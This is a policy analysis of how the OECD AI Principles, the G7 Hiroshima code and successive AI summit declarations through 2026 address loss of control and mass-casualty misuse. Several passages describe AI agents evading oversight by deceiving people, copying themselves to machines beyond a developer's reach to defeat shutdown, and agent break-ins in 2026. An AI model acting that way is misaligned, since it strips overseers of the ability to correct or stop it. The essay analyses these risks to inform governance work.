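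In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). This led to a voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD expects will make companies' safety measures easier to compare. Companies write their own reports, so an outsider can see what a developer says it does about biological risks but cannot tell from the report whether those measures work.

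### The new definition of an AI system

The OECD made its first change in the same weeks. In its definition of an AI system, it replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.

The OECD explained that the change reflects a scientific consensus that objectives can be implicit, for example when a system is "capable of learning new objectives". It gave the example of ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through training on human feedback, rather than through explicit programming. The OECD also added that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment", since some keep changing while in use.

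The responsible committee approved the revised definition's wording on 16 October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to the OECD's notes to the current text. The definition was therefore not a response to the summit, although the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, six days after the summit ended. The OECD cites technical accuracy and the arrival of generative AI, which produces text and images, as reasons for the revision. It also saw an opportunity to align its definition with laws and policies then in preparation, including in the EU and Japan. In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum, which presents the changes as support for the definition's "continued relevance and technical soundness".

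The OECD's revised definition makes a modest difference for loss of control. A developer can no longer argue that an agent with a goal of its own falls outside the definition, so the principles still apply when they matter most. However, although the OECD acknowledged that systems can learn objectives nobody gave them, it did not ask anyone to find out what those objectives are.

### The revision of May 2024

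The OECD made larger changes on 3 May 2024, when its Council met at ministerial level. These are the ones that bear on extreme risks:

| Subject | 2019 text | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, 1.2(b) | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Misuse, 1.2(b) | No mention in this clause | "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" |
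| Acceptable risk, 1.4(a) | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Stopping a system, 1.4(b) | No clause | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
| Retirement, in the definition of the lifecycle | A decision during operation | Also a phase of its own |
| Open tools, 2.1(b) | Investment in open datasets | Investment in "open-source tools and open datasets" |

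In its report to the Council that April, the OECD (2024) said it had proposed the clause on stopping a system "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it described as a key topic at the UK's summit and at the forthcoming ones in Korea and France. Six months after the Bletchley governments borrowed the OECD's general vocabulary, the OECD in turn took up their concern about control.

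The OECD was not always so open about this. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the update, presents the principles as a response to "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official views. The two accounts are compatible, because an override is useful both for a faulty hiring tool and for an agent that has escaped its developer, and governments that disagreed about the second danger could still accept the clause because of the first. In the OECD's press release, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann gave general-purpose and generative AI as the reason for the revision.

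The report to the Council also includes governments' answers to a questionnaire. Most respondents chose cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI. The chart of risks used only seven responses, when the Recommendation had 46 adherents, so it is weak evidence of what adherents thought. One government wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against risks from frontier AI. Others wanted the OECD to assess how far the principles applied to frontier models. The OECD still concluded that the Recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall".

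### Do the new clauses cover loss of control?

Under the new principle 1.4(b), "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate," so that people can override, repair or decommission a system if it risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". This meets all three conditions for covering loss of control, with much less interpretation than the 2019 text needs. An agent that acts against its operator's intent shows undesired behaviour by any reading. The duty also applies before harm occurs, since a risk is enough to trigger it.

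Of all the changes since 2019, the OECD clause does the most to close the gap. It is stronger in one way than Japan's 2017 draft guidelines, under which developers only had to consider shutdown and disconnection, because it calls for mechanisms that "ensure" people can act. It is also more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention shutdown.

The clause still does not identify who should put the mechanisms in place, so a reader has to rely on the general call for AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles". If a company builds an app on another firm's model and the model begins to misbehave, the app company can switch off its own service, but only the developer can withdraw the model from everyone. The sensible reading is that each needs a mechanism for the part it controls. However, a developer that wanted to avoid the cost could cite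 the words "as appropriate" to justify not building one.

The clause also depends on someone noticing the problem, which OpenAI seems not to have done during the Medicare portal breach. The revised principle 1.2(b) helps a little, because "oversight" suggests continuing supervision, whereas the earlier word, "determination", suggested a person making a decision. But the OECD did not say how much supervision a fast-moving agent needs.

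A more capable system might work around the mechanism, for example by copying itself to machines that its developer does not own, where a shutdown command would be of little use. To prevent this, the developer would have to test the mechanism against a system that is trying to defeat it, and stop training if the test failed. Neither step is in the text, though a strict reader could infer both from the word "ensure", much as one in 2019 could infer an off switch from "safe".

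The revision also covers fewer governments than the principles it amended. The OECD counted 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU. China and India, which had accepted the 2019 wording through the G20, were not among them. The G20's principles are a separate text, so a change at the OECD does not alter them. So although China has accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning about problems of control, it has not accepted the OECD's clause on what to do about them.

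### Do they cover mass-casualty misuse?

Under the revised principle 1.2(b), AI actors should also have safeguards against risks from "intentional misuse", which clearly covers a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen. This wording settles the old argument over whether "misuse" includes deliberate crime.

The OECD's report to the Council gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what malicious actors might do, and does not mention biological weapons in its explanation of the change. The revision gives disinformation far more attention, with its own sentence in principle 1.2(a) and a new clause on "information integrity" in principle 1.4(c). The wording of the change is general enough to include a biological attack, but a company looking for guidance on the subject would find more in the Hiroshima code.

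The new phrase also sits slightly awkwardly in the principle on human rights and democratic values, where it appears as a purpose of human oversight. A company can apply it by having staff review suspicious conversations and close accounts. It fits less well with measures that need no human supervision, such as removing dangerous material from training data, although "mechanisms and safeguards" is broad enough to include them.

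The addition to principle 1.5(c) may be more useful. Under it, companies should manage risks "via co-operation between different AI actors", their suppliers and their users. In the earlier example of a biology model, the new wording gives the developer and the app company a reason to tell each other what they know, which the 2019 text did not.

The revision arguably made matters worse on published model weights. The OECD added "open-source tools" to the list of things governments should encourage investment in, because open source had been "critical to AI's development to date". That is fair, and most open tools are harmless. But the OECD made no exception for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, even though its own *Digital Economy Outlook*, published the same month, contained a clear warning. The Outlook's chapter on AI, *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024),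 notes that open models may have "non-existent or weak safeguards against use by bad actors".

### What the OECD's experts concluded

After its 2022 workshop on existential risk, the OECD created a standing Expert Group on AI Futures. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) observed that policy discussions often covered existing problems while the long-term implications "remain largely unknown". The group first met on 13 July 2023, almost four months before Bletchley. The *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) lists 54 experts from at least 21 countries and includes defence among their fields, which no officials in the 2018 group had represented. The new group's three co-chairs were the Asilomar signatory Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery.

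By its fifth meeting, the group had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to an OECD (2024) summary. It then chose ten of each for the OECD report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*.

OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of that report, includes misaligned objectives among the ten risks. It warns that as AI becomes more autonomous, the harm could include "possible catastrophic consequences". The Recommendation does not use the word "catastrophic", but the summary's example is mild, a program that reviews job applications and repeats past discrimination. The list also includes sophisticated cyberattacks, disasters in critical systems such as power and water supply, and races between companies or countries that put speed ahead of safety. The OECD's summary of the ten risks does not mention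 biological weapons.

The priority actions go well beyond the Recommendation. Under them, governments would ban "red line" uses of AI, make liability clearer, require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models, and co-operate on safety standards so that competition does not reward recklessness. They are experts' conclusions, and no government has to accept them.

The OECD is still cautious about loss of control. In *The future of artificial intelligence*, it reports that some experts think people could lose control of AGI because it is difficult to align machines with human preferences. It adds that others dispute whether AGI is plausible, and that some consider the subject a distraction from nearer risks. The paper is more open about how loss of control could happen than the 2019 companion report, which said only that AGI would amplify the risks of narrow AI. The later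 paper predates the break-ins of 2026, which involved agents that nobody described as AGI.

#### Thresholds for advanced AI

In November 2024 the group discussed how much risk is too much, a question the Recommendation leaves open. Researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI presented a survey of 166 members of the OECD's expert network, along with 45 responses from the public. The OECD (2024) reports broad agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce.

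Participants in the meeting agreed much less about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Measurement was also a basic problem, because nobody has reliable methods for estimating these risks. Participants compared thresholds with speed limits, which make sense because danger rises steeply with speed and police can measure speed. A developer can measure the computing power used in training almost as easily, but that number is a poor guide to whether a model would help a terrorist or resist shutdown. Some participants distinguished estimating a risk, which is a scientific task, from choosing how much of it to tolerate, which is a value judgment that better tests will not settle.

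Participants at the same meeting considered projects for 2025 on AI agents, on red lines in high-risk industries and on designing AI to be safe from the start. They settled on scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop and affect different sectors, which was a less contentious topic.

The OECD's later work has mostly been about measurement and reporting. In 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI systems' abilities with those of humans. In September of that year it published an analysis of companies' first reports under the Hiroshima framework. Both could help governments anticipate dangerous abilities, but neither changes what a developer should do about them. The next report on the Recommendation to the OECD Council is not due until 2029.

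### The summits after Bletchley

The Bletchley governments had promised to meet again, and the names of the later summits suggest that the focus moved away from safety. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

#### Seoul: a more exact warning

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* (2024) less than three weeks after the OECD revised its principles. They used the milder-sounding term "severe risks" instead of catastrophic harm, but described the dangers much more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. They warned that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting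 itself without permission.

The second description is the best account of loss of control in any of these intergovernmental texts. It is specific enough for a developer to test for, unlike Bletchley's "unintended issues of control". Ministers also planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below it. Neither the 2019 text nor the Bletchley Declaration contains such a stopping rule, but letting each company set its own level weakens the rule.

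Fewer of the leading AI powers supported the sharper wording. The United States and India accepted the ministerial statement, but China, which had accepted the Declaration six months earlier, did not. This fits Matt Clifford's view that governments could not have repeated the Bletchley agreement by then, though China's absence does not prove that the wording was the reason.

#### Paris and New Delhi: other priorities

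Catastrophic and frontier risks received little attention at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". On trust and safety, it itself promises only to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. It contains neither the shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul nor Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm.

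The statement had more than 60 signatories, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", as quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The UK also found it unclear on global governance, but agreed with much of the rest and signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability. US vice-president JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

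The United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, considered the Paris statement too weak on security, while the United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, had come to oppose AI regulation more broadly. Restoring the words "catastrophic harm" might have satisfied the United Kingdom but would probably not have persuaded the United States to sign.

A year later, more than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China and the two countries that had declined to sign the previous one, the United States and the United Kingdom. It is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI is close to the language of 2019. Governments regained the broad agreement they had reached at Bletchley by leaving out that declaration's unusual warning of catastrophic harm.

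The scientific work that the summits commissioned continued to give governments evidence about extreme risks, which the Seoul and Paris declarations hardly mentioned. Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, had an interim edition for Seoul and a full one for Paris. It covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider risks to society.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

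Campaigners tried to bring the subject back through the United Nations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the General Assembly's session in September 2025, lists engineered pandemics among the dangers. More than 300 prominent people supported it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. They wanted governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached one.

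A series of voluntary arrangements has followed the break-ins of summer 2026. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's name does not signal a focus on extreme risk. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026). An auditor could check whether an off switch works, which no earlier text in this line provides for. But the accord is between one government and its companies, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027.

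The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". Alerts would address one of the clearest failures in the Medicare case. But the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it does not continue the work on thresholds that ministers began in Seoul. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

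Two proposals could reach more countries. Al Jazeera (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

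The choice of forum matters because the G20, whose members include China, India and the United States, still has the principles it adopted in 2019. These include the phrase "capacity for human determination" but no clause on stopping a system. Even a G20 compact that only repeated the OECD's sentence on overriding AI systems would extend it to the largest countries that have never accepted it.
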